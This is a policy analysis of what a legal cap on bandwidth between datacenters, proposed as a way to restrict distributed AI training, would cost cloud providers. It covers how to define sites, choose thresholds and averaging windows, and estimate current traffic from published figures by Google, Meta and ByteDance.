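# What a Cap on Bandwidth Between Datacenters Would Cost Cloud Providers, and Whether Commercial Uses Could Be Exempted

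## Links between datacenters and the case for capping them

A datacenter is a building, or several on one campus, that houses servers and data storage with the power and cooling they need. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many datacenters and rent out the servers and storage in them. They group neighboring datacenters into regions with names like Frankfurt or Oregon. Most regions contain several availability zones, which are groups of datacenters with separate power and network connections, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. A private long-distance network called the backbone connects a company's regions across countries and under oceans. Datacenter interconnect is the fiber and equipment that carry data between datacenters over any distance.

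A link cap would be a legal limit on how much data may pass between datacenters. Lawmakers could set it as a rate, in gigabits per second, or as a volume per day or month. They would also have to define a site, since the cap would not apply to traffic within one. The idea comes from efforts to let governments limit the training of very capable AI models, because developers can now spread that training over several datacenters. But the same fiber also carries backups, database traffic, video and much else that nobody is trying to restrict.

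### Why one company's sites exchange data

Datacenters can fail, and many users live far from the nearest one. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a request from Sydney to a server in Virginia takes about 150 milliseconds to go there and back, not counting processing time. Keeping copies of data in several datacenters helps with both problems, but the provider must then update every copy.

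A cap would affect at least five commercial uses. Disaster recovery keeps a second version of a company's systems in another region, ready to take over when the first goes down. The links partly determine how much recent data the company loses (the recovery point) and how long service stays down (the recovery time). Replication keeps copies of the same data in several places during normal operation. Synchronous replication makes each change wait until the other copy confirms it, while asynchronous replication lets the other copy run slightly behind. Content distribution sends video, web pages and software updates to storage near users. Inference failover sends users' requests for a trained AI model to another region when one is down or full, and the other region must hold its own copy of the model. Storage tiering moves rarely read data to slower, cheaper storage, sometimes in a different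 region, and brings it back when someone wants it.

A cap would affect some of these uses more than others. A provider can delay copying an old archive until the weekend, but a payment system that keeps synchronous copies stalls if the link slows for a second.

### Why a limit on training reaches the links

The usual way to train one model on many chips is data parallelism. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how several copies of the model train at the same time, each on a share of the training data. Each copy adjusts its own parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and the copies then exchange updates to synchronize. In the standard method this happens at every step, and an update is about as large as the model itself. When the copies are in different datacenters, the updates travel over the links between them. AI companies already train models across multiple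 datacenters, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, though neither has published the distances between the sites.

Links between datacenters are a problem for any law that limits the size of a single site. A developer barred from building one site with 100,000 chips could build ten sites with 10,000 each, link them, and do much of the same work. Lawmakers who limit the size of sites therefore have a reason to limit the links as well. The links matter less with low-communication training, in which sites work separately for many steps between exchanges of updates, but how much less is disputed.

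A cap is one of several answers to this, and not the most popular. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers what to do if training spreads over many small clusters. It suggests a ceiling on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower ceiling on their size, monitoring by internet providers for suspicious transfers, and work by intelligence agencies, but it does not list a cap on the links. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers the cap directly and judges it likely ineffective against a determined and capable developer. Rahman is writing about a developer who hides small clusters, so the finding applies only in part to large cloud sites that anyone can find. It still matters here because a less effective cap would justify less commercial damage.

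### From fixed sets to the 25-gigabit definition

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea of restricting AI chips through their networking to *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organization RAND. The report used the term "fixed set" for a small group of chips that have fast connections to one another but can't easily be networked with other chips. RAND was looking for technical conditions under which the United States might exempt some chips from its export controls, and the networking limit began as one of those conditions.

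*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names unauthorized training and unauthorized datacenters as two kinds of violation that a treaty might need to detect. An unauthorized datacenter could, for example, be one that exceeds a "maximum computing capacity limit or networking limit". The definition gives no numbers and doesn't specify whether the networking limit applies to connections inside the datacenter or to those leading out of it.

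Scher and Thiergart (2024) give figures for a bandwidth cap inside a datacenter in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. In their hypothetical datacenter, chips are divided into pods of 128. Connections within a pod run at the usual speeds of 400 gigabits per second or more, while those between pods are limited to about 1 megabit per second. That is enough to run a trained model, because questions and answers pass in and out as short text, but far too little for pods to train a model together, because they would have to exchange updates the size of the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Scher and Thiergart estimate that the two requirements differ by a factor of about 1.5 million, before allowing for training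 methods that need less communication.

Even this limit would interfere with permitted work, because loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that opens the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Their cap needs an exception even for a task as basic as loading the model, which is a reason to doubt that a cap could work without exceptions.

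Sarbakysh and Moskvin later built a small version with two machines and four AI chips. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second, below their threshold of 1 megabyte per second. A low-communication training run that synchronized only every 500 steps was still detectable from its bursts of traffic. Loading a model exceeded the threshold in this test too. The results are encouraging, but the test was small, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that an operator could easily falsify the readings because their monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines.

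Proposals for a general halt to large training runs have since taken up the idea. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include fixed sets among the mechanisms of a "Compute Pause Button", and draw most of those mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. The number that matters most for links between sites comes from a different document, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also at MIRI. The draft would ban the largest training runs and put every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility under monitoring. A cluster falls under the rule if its computing power exceeds that of 16 H100s, an AI chip from Nvidia; sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if any of these holds:

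- they are physically in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between the machines that hold them exceeds 25 gigabits per second;
- a network joins them to perform work together.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the choice of 25 gigabits. The figure is lower than the speeds at which AI machines normally exchange data, and higher than almost any internet connection to a home or to a facility other than a datacenter. It therefore separates datacenters from other sites, but the stated reasons do not include commercial traffic such as a bank's data replication or a video service's streams. The post keeps the 25-gigabit figure but amends the definition of a cluster, because new work on distributed training had exposed a gap in it. A cluster now also falls under the rule if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total,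 the amount on sixteen H100s.

Under the draft, this figure limits bandwidth only for an operator that wants two small groups of chips to count separately and so escape registration. Any other operator may send as much as it likes between two groups, provided it declares them and admits inspectors, and its only cost is that of inspection. A true cap at this level would be severe for a cloud site, because sending one petabyte (a million gigabytes) at 25 gigabits per second takes almost four days, even if the link carries nothing else.

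Article VII of the draft does allow restrictions on bandwidth. The treaty's technical body may limit traffic "between different chips, or between chips and their datacenter network" to distinguish permitted use of a model from prohibited training. These limits, too, apply within a datacenter.

### Limits inside a site and limits between sites

Most of the published work concerns racks and pods within a datacenter, and its results do not transfer easily to links between datacenters. A pod limit affects only AI chips. If those chips are answering text requests, their legitimate traffic is tiny, so a regulator can set the limit far above it and still far below what training needs. A cap between sites also affects servers with no AI chips, and much of the traffic it covers is inherently high-volume. It is an open question whether there is a comfortable gap between commercial and training traffic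 on these links.

The effect on cloud providers would depend heavily on which sites the cap covered. The MIRI draft calls for countries to avoid housing AI chips alongside other computer hardware. If providers did that, a cap on the AI sites alone would mainly affect inference failover and leave most backups and databases untouched. According to the notes to the draft, however, AI chips often share buildings with other machines today, and separating them could be more trouble than monitoring mixed buildings.

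The proposal most similar to a cap on bandwidth between datacenters is meant to prevent the theft of AI models. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2024 to limit how much data may leave an entire datacenter, so that a thief would need a prohibitively long time to copy a model out of it. Scher and Thiergart compare their pods with this proposal. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the AI company Anthropic includes limits of this kind in its security measures, so at least one company has accepted a restriction on outgoing traffic. But Anthropic chose the restriction to protect its own models, while a legal cap would be imposed on cloud providers whose business is moving other people's data. Preventing theft and deterring training across sites also call for different limits. Scher and Thiergart point out that a link slow enough to need ten hours for one exchange of updates might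 deter such training, but a thief would be willing to wait ten hours for a finished model.

### What governments have done

No government is known to have imposed or proposed a limit on traffic between datacenters, though a pending bill could contain one. The closest US measure was a reporting rule in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the rule, which required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. The order covered machines in a single datacenter and did not limit connection speeds. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The paper also covers the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and Britain's voluntary testing of models, neither of which restricts links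 between datacenters.

The United States has regulated connection speed in one other case, its 2022 export controls on AI chips, which relied partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Where the Chips Fall* that officials relied too heavily on this speed and did not foresee how easily manufacturers could get around the rule, for instance by understating the speed or selling chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. The rule applied to products at the point of sale, so it is weak evidence about fiber between buildings, but it does suggest that a cap should be based on measured traffic, since declared capacity is easy to understate.

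Current US policy supports datacenter expansion rather than limits. A July 2025 order offers loans, grants and tax incentives for large datacenters and related projects, including networking equipment, according to the White House summary *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

Anyone estimating the cost of a link cap therefore has no precedent to work from. They need to work out what cloud providers and their customers would lose if the law limited the links to a given rate, and whether exemptions for commercial uses could prevent that loss without also letting through the updates that a training run needs to send.

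## Deciding what the cap counts

A cap of 1 terabit per second might cost a cloud provider very little or disrupt most of its services, depending on what the law counts toward it. Before lawmakers pick a number, they have to decide where a site ends, which sites the cap covers, how to measure the traffic, and whether to limit each link, each pair of sites or each site's total.

### Where a site ends

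Amazon Web Services (AWS) has 123 availability zones in 39 regions. According to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are many kilometers apart but all within 100 kilometers of each other, and the dedicated fiber between them is fast enough for synchronous replication. Zones in a Microsoft region are usually within 100 kilometers of each other too, and Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* gives a target round-trip time of about 2 milliseconds between them.

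If the cap counts each building or zone as a separate site, it applies to all copying between zones, much of which is automatic. AWS's *REL10-BP01 Deploy the workload to multiple locations* lists several services that copy data across zones by default, including the file storage service S3 and the databases Aurora and DynamoDB. A small business that keeps its files with Amazon would therefore depend on capped links, even if it had never thought about disaster recovery.

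If a whole region counts as one site, the cap applies only to traffic between regions, and databases can still copy data between zones without restriction. But a developer could then split a training run over several datacenters in the same region without being subject to the cap. Lawmakers could close this gap by also treating the region as one site for the limit on size. That seems better than capping the links between zones, which would restrict the databases' copying too.

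Regions are a poor legal unit, though, because providers decide what belongs to each one. Google Cloud describes zones and regions as "logical abstractions" of the underlying hardware. Its regions in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal each have three zones housed in only one or two datacenters, so a cap on bandwidth between zones could apply to cables inside a single building. Google also has AI zones, which hold large numbers of AI chips and can be in a different city from the rest of their region. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* lists one in Austin that belongs to the Dallas region, about 300 kilometers away, and one in Lincoln, Nebraska, that belongs to the Council Bluffs region in Iowa. According to Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones*, AI zones are typically within a "5ms radius" of the ordinary ones. That allows up to 500 kilometers of fiber if the 5 milliseconds cover a round trip,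 and 1,000 if they are one way. A cap on bandwidth between Google's regions would not count these links, although they connect large AI sites to distant datacenters.

The choice would also affect customers unevenly. Some Microsoft regions have no zones, so a customer there who wants a copy of their data safe from a local disaster may have to send it to another region, and the cap would count that transfer. A customer in a region with several zones would get similar protection by copying data between zones, which the cap would not count.

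A distance rule avoids most of these problems. The law could treat buildings as one site if each is within 100 kilometers of every other. AWS's zones and most of Microsoft's would stay together, Austin would be separate from Dallas, and it wouldn't matter what a provider called a region. Lincoln and Council Bluffs are only about 85 kilometers apart and would still count as one site, so the limit on size would have to address that case. The rule needs to cover every pair of buildings because, if a building only had to be near the next one, a string of buildings across a continent could count as one site.

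Some of the necessary metering already exists. Google Cloud charges nothing for traffic within a zone, a little between zones in a region and more between regions, so it must measure traffic at those boundaries. Microsoft doesn't charge for traffic between zones in a region, so it may have less reason to measure it precisely.

### Which sites the cap covers

A cap on all datacenters is the simplest to write. Nobody has to count chips, and no operator gains by hiding them. But it also restricts datacenters that store email archives and hospital records, although its target, AI training, happens in a small share of datacenters.

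A cap on sites with AI chips avoids that only if the threshold is high enough. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s for their draft treaty partly because individuals very rarely own more, but that threshold would also cover ordinary cloud datacenters. One rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips exceeds it, and so does a group of 32 of Google's v6e chips. Google rents out v6e chips in seven ordinary zones on four continents, so a single rack could bring a general-purpose cloud site under the cap. A threshold of several thousand chips would leave out many such sites, but a developer could then link several sites just below it.

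Even with a high threshold, the cap can count ordinary traffic, because AI chips and ordinary servers often share a campus. Suppose a campus has ten buildings of ordinary servers, which hold a bank's backups, and one hall of AI chips. If the cap treats the whole campus as one site, the bank's backups and the AI hall use up the same allowance. If it treats the hall as a separate site, it counts only the data that enters and leaves the hall, and the bank is unaffected.

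Drawing the boundary around the hall would hamper AI work, because AI chips constantly use storage outside it. Google recommends that customers keep training data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) in the ordinary zones. Google Cloud also offers a cache near the chips, which fetches a file across the regional network once and then serves it locally. With such a cache, a tight limit on the hall would slow the first reading of the data much more than later readings. Inspectors would also have more work, since they would need to install meters inside the campus and look for cables that bypass them. Even so, the hall is probably the better boundary on a mixed campus, because most of the burden would fall on the users of AI chips.

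A shared backbone makes it harder to tell whose traffic is whose. *Network Entitlement* (Ahuja, Dangui and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's backbone, which carries storage, advertising, news feed and AI traffic together. Meta doesn't treat a new AI cluster as a separate user of the network, and normally adds the cluster's demand to that of one or more existing large services. A rule that capped "AI traffic" on this backbone would depend on labels that Meta would first have to create.

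Microsoft has gone further toward separating the two. *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that joins Microsoft's newest AI datacenters, in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, so that they can work on the same training job. The separation is incomplete, because the AI sites also connect to the rest of Microsoft's cloud and, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the dedicated network will itself serve exabytes of storage and millions of ordinary processor cores. If the law capped only the dedicated network, Microsoft could move traffic to the sites' other links. A meter at the edge of each AI site would measure traffic on both routes.

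### Capacity, peak, average or volume

Installed capacity is the easiest thing to inspect, because an official can count the fibers and the equipment at each end. But providers install more than they use, so that traffic can switch to another route when someone cuts a cable. Under a capacity cap, a provider with two routes, each able to carry the whole load, would have to halve its normal traffic or give up the spare route. Either change would hurt the provider without helping to control training.

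A cap on the peak rate doesn't count idle fiber. But every peak rate is an average over some short period, because at any instant a link is either sending data at full speed or sending none. If a law caps the peak rate without specifying that period, whoever measures the traffic will choose it.

The remaining options, an average rate over a stated window and a total volume, are the same limit in different units. One terabit per second averaged over a day is 10.8 petabytes a day.

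The period over which a cap averages traffic can matter as much as the rate it allows. Suppose a provider sends 10 terabits per second for one hour and nothing for the rest of the day. Under a cap of 1 terabit per second, it would be at ten times the limit if traffic were averaged over that hour, but at less than half the limit if traffic were averaged over the day, because its daily average is 10/24, or about 0.42 terabits per second.

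A longer window would help systems whose traffic comes in spikes, such as Meta's Coldstorage. Its traffic spikes regularly because Meta saves power by switching on one rack of storage servers at a time. Traffic from Warmstorage, another Meta storage system, rises and falls smoothly over the day. A short window would restrict Coldstorage much more, even if both systems sent the same total. Ahuja and colleagues report that Meta forecasts storage traffic from each day's highest six-hour average, but forecasts advertising traffic from the 99th percentile, the level that traffic exceeds only 1 percent of the time. An hourly window would therefore be stricter on storage than the measure Meta uses to plan its own network.

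A long window has drawbacks too. It helps low-communication training, which sends its updates in bursts. It also creates a risk for ordinary customers. A provider that uses up its daily allowance by evening has to either break the law or stop all traffic between its datacenters, including payments. Providers would therefore hold some of the allowance back, and an estimate of the loss should include that reserve.

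Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a recent proposal for limits inside datacenters, gives an example of a completely worded cap. It recommends 1 gigabit per second in each direction for each pod of 72 AI chips, averaged over 60 seconds and measured where the pod connects to the wider network. The paper estimates that the heaviest legitimate traffic, from requests full of images, is 30 to 60 megabytes per second, and sets the cap to allow at least twice that. The number is no use for links between cloud sites, where traffic is far more varied, but the wording and method would still apply.

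### Per link, per pair or per site

A limit on each link would achieve almost nothing, because an operator could add more links. That leaves a choice between limiting the bandwidth between each pair of sites and limiting each site's total bandwidth to all other sites.

In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, an advertising service in region A sends 300 gigabits per second to region B, 100 to C, and 250 each to D and E, for a total of 900. If each pair of regions has a limit equal to its current traffic, the service can't shift 200 gigabits per second from B to C, even though its total would stay the same. A single limit of 900 for region A would allow the shift.

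Meta found this flexibility expensive on its own network because it guarantees bandwidth to its services. To cover every possible traffic pattern, it would have to reserve 900 gigabits toward each of the four destinations, or 3,600 in total. Meta compromises by grouping destinations, which halves the reservation in this example. A government that sets a cap doesn't guarantee anyone bandwidth, so it can allow the same flexibility without building any network capacity.

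Site totals are also steadier than traffic between pairs of datacenters. Meta (2021) says it stopped forecasting traffic for every pair partly because services don't all surge at once, which makes most surges harmless. A limit on the total can therefore be set closer to normal traffic than limits on pairs could, without constant breaches.

A regulator could apply a limit on pairs of sites to only the two AI sites it was worried about. But limits on pairs become looser as a company adds sites. With 20 sites and a limit of 1 terabit per second for each pair, every site could send a total of 19 terabits per second. Two sites could also exceed their limit by sending data through a third. A limit on each site's total traffic handles both problems better. It would give a huge site the same limit as a small one, though, so lawmakers might want to scale it with size.

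### Three reference caps

The estimates that follow use three caps on a site's total traffic in each direction: 25 gigabits, 1 terabit and 10 terabits per second. These are illustrations, not recommendations. The 25-gigabit figure comes from the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster, and the other two are round numbers.

| Reference cap | Most data in a day, each way | Time to send one petabyte |
|---|---|---|
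| 25 gigabits per second | 270 terabytes | 3.7 days |
| 1 terabit per second | 10.8 petabytes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 terabits per second | 108 petabytes | 13 minutes |

Microsoft connects each AI chip in its newest datacenters at 800 gigabits per second, so the middle cap would limit an entire site to little more than the network speed of one chip.

The effect of each of the three choices depends on the others. Suppose a region has three zones, each sending 4 terabits per second to the other two, and the region as a whole sends 0.8 terabits per second to other regions. A 1-terabit cap costs the provider nothing if the region counts as the site. If each zone counts as a site, every zone sends at least four times the limit, and even a 3-terabit cap would be worse for the provider than a 1-terabit cap on the whole region.

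### Drafting mistakes and how they would show

Several errors would be hard to see in the text of a law but would appear in the traffic reports.

- The law identifies sites by the zone numbers that customers see. Microsoft numbers its zones differently for different customers, so one customer's zone 2 may be another's zone 3. Reports based on these numbers would place the same building in two zones, and the totals wouldn't add up. Street addresses would avoid this.
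- A site grows whenever its region does. AWS planned to add a zone in Maryland to the six in its Northern Virginia region, as Converge Digest (2025) reported. AWS had commercial reasons, but under a regional cap a provider could use the same step to take links out of the count. Reported traffic between regions would drop while the fiber stayed as busy as before.
- The cap counts only traffic between two covered sites. Two AI sites could then exchange updates through a storage site that has no AI chips. They would send each other almost nothing, but both would trade large bursts with the same storage site at about the same times. The remedy is to count everything that leaves or enters a covered site.
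- The cap counts only private fiber. After it took effect, traffic on the backbone would fall and traffic between the company's own sites over the public internet would rise. Each AWS zone reaches the internet through two transit centers, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*, so a regulator would at least know where to put the meters.
- The averaging window starts afresh at midnight. Under a cap of 1 terabit per second, a day's allowance lasts 2.4 hours at 10 terabits per second, so an operator could run at that speed for 4.8 hours across midnight. The reports would show bursts late in one day and early in the next. A rolling 24-hour window would prevent them.
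- The cap counts traffic that only passes through a site on its way elsewhere. Sites where many fibers meet would exceed the limit even when their own servers were quiet.
- The law doesn't mention direction. For a site that sends 0.8 terabits per second and receives 0.6, the provider would report 0.8 and the regulator might calculate 1.4, both from the same meter.

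## Measuring what the links carry today

To estimate the cost of a cap, an analyst first needs to know how much traffic the links carry now. Most public figures come from papers in which engineers at Google, Meta and ByteDance (the Chinese company that created TikTok) explain a piece of network software and mention the traffic in passing. These figures are rough measures of different things.

### Google's copying service

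Google copies files between its clusters with an internal service called Effingo. A cluster is a large group of servers run as one unit, and one datacenter can hold several. Google engineers presented a paper on Effingo in August 2024 at SIGCOMM, a leading computer networking conference. GIXtools' *Google’s scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024* (2024), a repost of a trade-press article, says Effingo copies more than 1.2 exabytes a day. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, so the average is about 111 terabits per second. The article also converts the daily figure to "more than 100 billion gigabytes", which is about eighty times too high. Gary Illyes of Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo*, gives a rate of about 14 terabytes per second, which is about the same as the 111-terabit average.

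ESnet, the network that connects the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, carried 1.77 exabytes in 2024. Effingo moves that much in a day and a half. Traffic across all of ESnet averaged about 0.45 terabits per second, which is below the middle reference cap for a single site.

The Effingo figure covers files that Google copies for its own services and for its cloud customers. Illyes mentions search indexes, ranking signals and perhaps people's photos. The figure leaves out anything that doesn't travel as a file copy, such as users' requests and, most likely, the small updates that keep copies of a live database in sync. Google's total traffic between sites could therefore be well above 111 terabits per second.

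It could also be lower, because some of the copies may never leave a site. The paper's abstract, in the conference program of ACM SIGCOMM (2024), puts the volume at over an exabyte a day "between dozens of clusters spread across continents". It doesn't separate copies between datacenters from copies between clusters in the same datacenter, and the other evidence on the split is indirect. Nawrot and Morton (2023), in *Effingo*, a post on Google's blog, give three reasons for copying data. Two of them, surviving a local disaster and putting data near its users, require copies in distant places. The third, evening out storage between full and empty clusters, can happen within one campus. GIXtools also mentions planned improvements to "cross-data center transfers", which suggests that there are other kinds. Most of the volume probably crosses between sites, but this is a guess based on the reasons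 for copying, which don't show how much data is copied for each.

The estimate depends most on the share of the volume that crosses between sites. Suppose Google has 30 sites. If every copy crosses, the average site sends 3.7 terabits per second, far above the 1-terabit cap. If only a quarter of the volume crosses, the average is 0.9 terabits, just under the cap. The average equals the cap when 27 percent crosses. Dividing 111 terabits per second by the number of sites assumes that all of the volume crosses.

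### Meta's backbone

According to Ahuja and colleagues, traffic on Meta's backbone grew from on the order of 10 terabits per second in 2017 to on the order of 100 in 2022. "On the order of 100" could mean from about 30 to 300. Software on roughly 100,000 servers measures this traffic as it leaves each server, so the figure should include each byte only once, however many links it crosses.

Meta sets its internal bandwidth limits by region and doesn't count traffic that stays within a region, which can be substantial. When a Meta service writes to Scribe, the company's log system, the data almost always stays in the region, but when another service reads the logs, the data mostly crosses between regions. A law that treated each building as a separate site would count both the writes and the reads, which would raise Meta's baseline.

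Meta's backbone connected 85 points of presence and more than 25 datacenters in 2024, according to Converge Digest's *Meta’s Networking @Scale* (2024), a report on a talk by two Meta engineers. Points of presence are smaller sites where a company's network meets other networks close to users. Dividing the 2022 traffic by the 2024 number of datacenters gives a rough average per datacenter, assuming that datacenters send all of the traffic.

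| Reading of "on the order of 100" | Average sent per site, with 25 sites |
|---|---|
| 30 terabits per second | 1.2 terabits per second |
| 100 terabits per second | 4 terabits per second |
| 300 terabits per second | 12 terabits per second |

The average site exceeds the 1-terabit cap on all three readings, but exceeds the 10-terabit cap only on the highest. The 25-gigabit cap would allow less than 1 percent of the middle reading. Real sites differ widely from these averages. For one of Meta's storage services, three source regions sent 67 percent of the traffic that reached a given destination. A cap could therefore disrupt a few busy sites even if the average site were well below it.

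In each priority class that Ahuja and colleagues chart, fewer than ten services produce most of the traffic, and thousands of others share the rest. Most of the big ones are storage systems of some kind, including the log system, the data warehouse, Warmstorage and Coldstorage. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about Meta's backbone by asking about ten services.

### Priority classes and what can wait

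When a link is full, the network has to delay or drop some traffic, so large operators sort their traffic into priority classes in advance. Meta uses four classes, and its network team allocates bandwidth to the highest class first and works down. Each service gets an agreed rate, and the network moves anything above that rate to the lowest-priority queue, whatever class it started in. The excess still gets through if the link has room, but it is the first traffic to be delayed or dropped.

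One service can use several classes. Most of Warmstorage's traffic is data in a lower class, but the small amount of control traffic that coordinates the system travels in a higher one. Meta treats the two differently, but an exemption for "storage" as a whole would treat them the same.

Google's copying service, Effingo, also suggests that much storage traffic is flexible. According to GIXtools, Effingo is designed to use bandwidth smoothly rather than to finish each transfer as fast as possible. Nawrot and Morton add that it doesn't matter much exactly where rarely read data and data for large batch computing jobs are stored. A provider could postpone or skip some copies of that data.

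ByteDance has published the most detailed recent breakdown. *Net-P4ct* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a backbone that joins tens of the company's own datacenters and reaches servers it rents from other cloud providers. The backbone's capacity is on the order of 100 terabits per second, which isn't comparable with Meta's traffic because ByteDance keeps part of that capacity spare for failures. The paper simplifies the company's traffic classes to two, high and low priority, and charts the main services in each.

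In the high-priority class, message queues (systems that pass short messages between programs) account for 31 percent of traffic, a business the paper doesn't name for 29 percent, and a cache for 18 percent. In the low-priority class, a distributed file system, which spreads files over many machines, accounts for 52 percent, machine learning for 21 percent, another storage system for 11 percent, and content distribution for 6 percent.

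These are shares of each traffic class, and Chen and colleagues don't say how the traffic divides between the two classes, so they can't be read as shares of the whole backbone. To show how much the split matters, the table multiplies the published shares by three assumed splits. It covers only the traffic labeled with each service's name in the class shown.

| Service and class | If 30% of traffic is low priority | If 50% is | If 80% is |
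|---|---|---|---|
| File system (low) | 16% of all traffic | 26% | 41% |
| Machine learning (low) | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| Content distribution (low) | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Message queues (high) | 22% | 15% | 6% |

Message queues account for more traffic than the file system under the first split, but under the last split the file system accounts for almost seven times as much as message queues. The file system's traffic can presumably wait longer, so a cap would hurt ByteDance much less under the last split than under the first, even if total traffic were the same.

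A priority class is also an imperfect guide to how long traffic can wait. Ahuja and colleagues say that Meta sorts traffic by business priority as well as by type. A nightly backup may have low priority and still have to finish by morning. The operators' promises to their own services don't show how long traffic can wait either. One of Meta's examples is an availability target of 0.9998, which means that the network may fail to carry all of the promised traffic for at most about 1.75 hours a year. This target limits how often bandwidth may fall short, but a regulator would need to know how late the data can arrive before anyone is worse off.

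### What AI has added

@Scale's *AI Impact on Backbone*, the summary of a talk at Meta's own networking conference, says that AI has increased traffic by 30 to 50 percent, although Meta first expected AI traffic to stay mainly inside its datacenters. One reason is that AI systems need fresh copies of data in many places, so Meta sends updates often. Another is that Meta can't always put the chips and the data they use in the same region. Some requests for trained models also go to a region other than the one where they arrived.

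The summary gives neither a starting date for the increase nor the base for the percentage. If Meta is comparing its traffic with what it would be without AI, AI makes up 23 to 33 percent of the total. That is close to machine learning's 21 percent share of ByteDance's low-priority traffic, though the two companies may define "AI" differently.

Any estimate of AI's share of traffic goes out of date quickly. Converge Digest reported in 2024 that AI traffic on Meta's backbone had more than doubled every year since 2022, while the backbone's capacity had grown by over 30 percent a year. If AI was a quarter of the traffic in 2024 and doubled each year after that, while everything else grew by 30 percent a year, AI would be 44 percent of the traffic by 2026, and total traffic would be about 2.3 times its 2024 level. Growth might well have slowed since 2024, but an estimate that uses the 2022 or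 2024 figures without adjusting them is probably too low.

Meta's list of reasons does not include the model updates that a cap is meant to restrict. Much of the traffic on the list does serve training, but it consists of large amounts of training data moving between regions, and a company can make many of those transfers ahead of time. Requests to trained models are ordinary commercial use. A regulator who saw "AI traffic" rising on a backbone therefore could not conclude that anyone was training one model across several sites.

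Meta also slowed the growth by placing work closer to the data, scheduling bulk transfers, and caching data to avoid fetching it from another region twice. Some of the traffic in any baseline therefore exists only because bandwidth was available, and the company could do without it at modest cost.

Google used to run two long-distance networks. B4 joined its datacenters, and B2 mainly carried traffic to and from the public internet. *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay et al., 2026) describes how Google merged them because cloud and AI workloads needed very high availability, rapid growth and frequent new features. A meter on B4 would once have given a fair idea of the traffic between datacenters. Measurement is harder on the merged network, because anyone measuring that traffic has to separate it from users' traffic by source, destination or label.

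Google's inference, like its training, increasingly spans several buildings and campuses, according to Converge Digest's *Google Details How Its Data Center and Global Networks* (2026). The article puts Google's private backbone at more than 7.75 million kilometers of cable, but cable length doesn't measure how much data the network carries.

### Why public figures don't give shares for the five uses

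The operators report traffic by service, but the five commercial uses cut across services. When ByteDance's file system sends a file to another region, the file could be a backup, a second copy for everyday use, an old video moving to cheaper storage, or training data. All four would be counted in the same 52 percent. Content distribution comes closest to having its own category, but the 6 percent covers only one class.

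Operators also have commercial reasons to stay vague. Three entries in ByteDance's high-priority class are labeled only "Business 1", "Business 2" and "Business 3". Together they make up 35 percent of the traffic in that class, and nobody outside the company can tell what they are used for.

Traffic on ordinary days is a poor guide to how much bandwidth some uses need. Inference failover may need almost none for months, then a great deal for an afternoon when a region goes down. The same is true of restoring a company's systems from a distant backup. Both would look trivial in a yearly average, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that a cap would barely affect them.

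The companies that publish these figures may not be typical either. Meta's backbone carries only its own services, so its figures include none of the backups or databases that a cloud provider carries for banks and hospitals. Effingo moves data for Google's cloud customers, mixed with data from Google Search and other internal services. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, could have a quite different mix of traffic, and a national estimate would depend heavily on them.

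Cloud providers may not know what their links carry. A provider can see that a customer sends 40 terabytes from Frankfurt to Dublin every night, but if the customer encrypts the data and runs its own software, the provider may be unable to tell whether the transfer is a backup or something else. Customers would have to supply some of the information.

### What to request from operators

A regulator with legal power to demand data could fill most of these gaps. The request should cover a full year, because a shorter period could miss the holiday peak or a serious failure, and it should ask for measured traffic. Forecasts and reservations are less reliable. Chen and colleagues report that ByteDance's teams often overestimate the bandwidth they need, so the company makes them pay part of the cost of what they reserve and don't use. Cloud providers facing a cap would have an even stronger reason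 to overestimate. The request should ask for:

- Volume by service. The ten largest services should each have their own entry, with one more for all the rest. For each entry, the operator should estimate how much belongs to each of the five uses, to training and to anything else, and explain how it made the estimate.
- Volume by pair of sites, in each direction. The operator should identify sites by street address, mark those with AI chips, and list traffic that only passes through a site separately.
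- Volume by hour, with the highest minute in each hour to catch short surges. A bug in a video app once pushed Meta's traffic to 50 percent above the forecast within three minutes.
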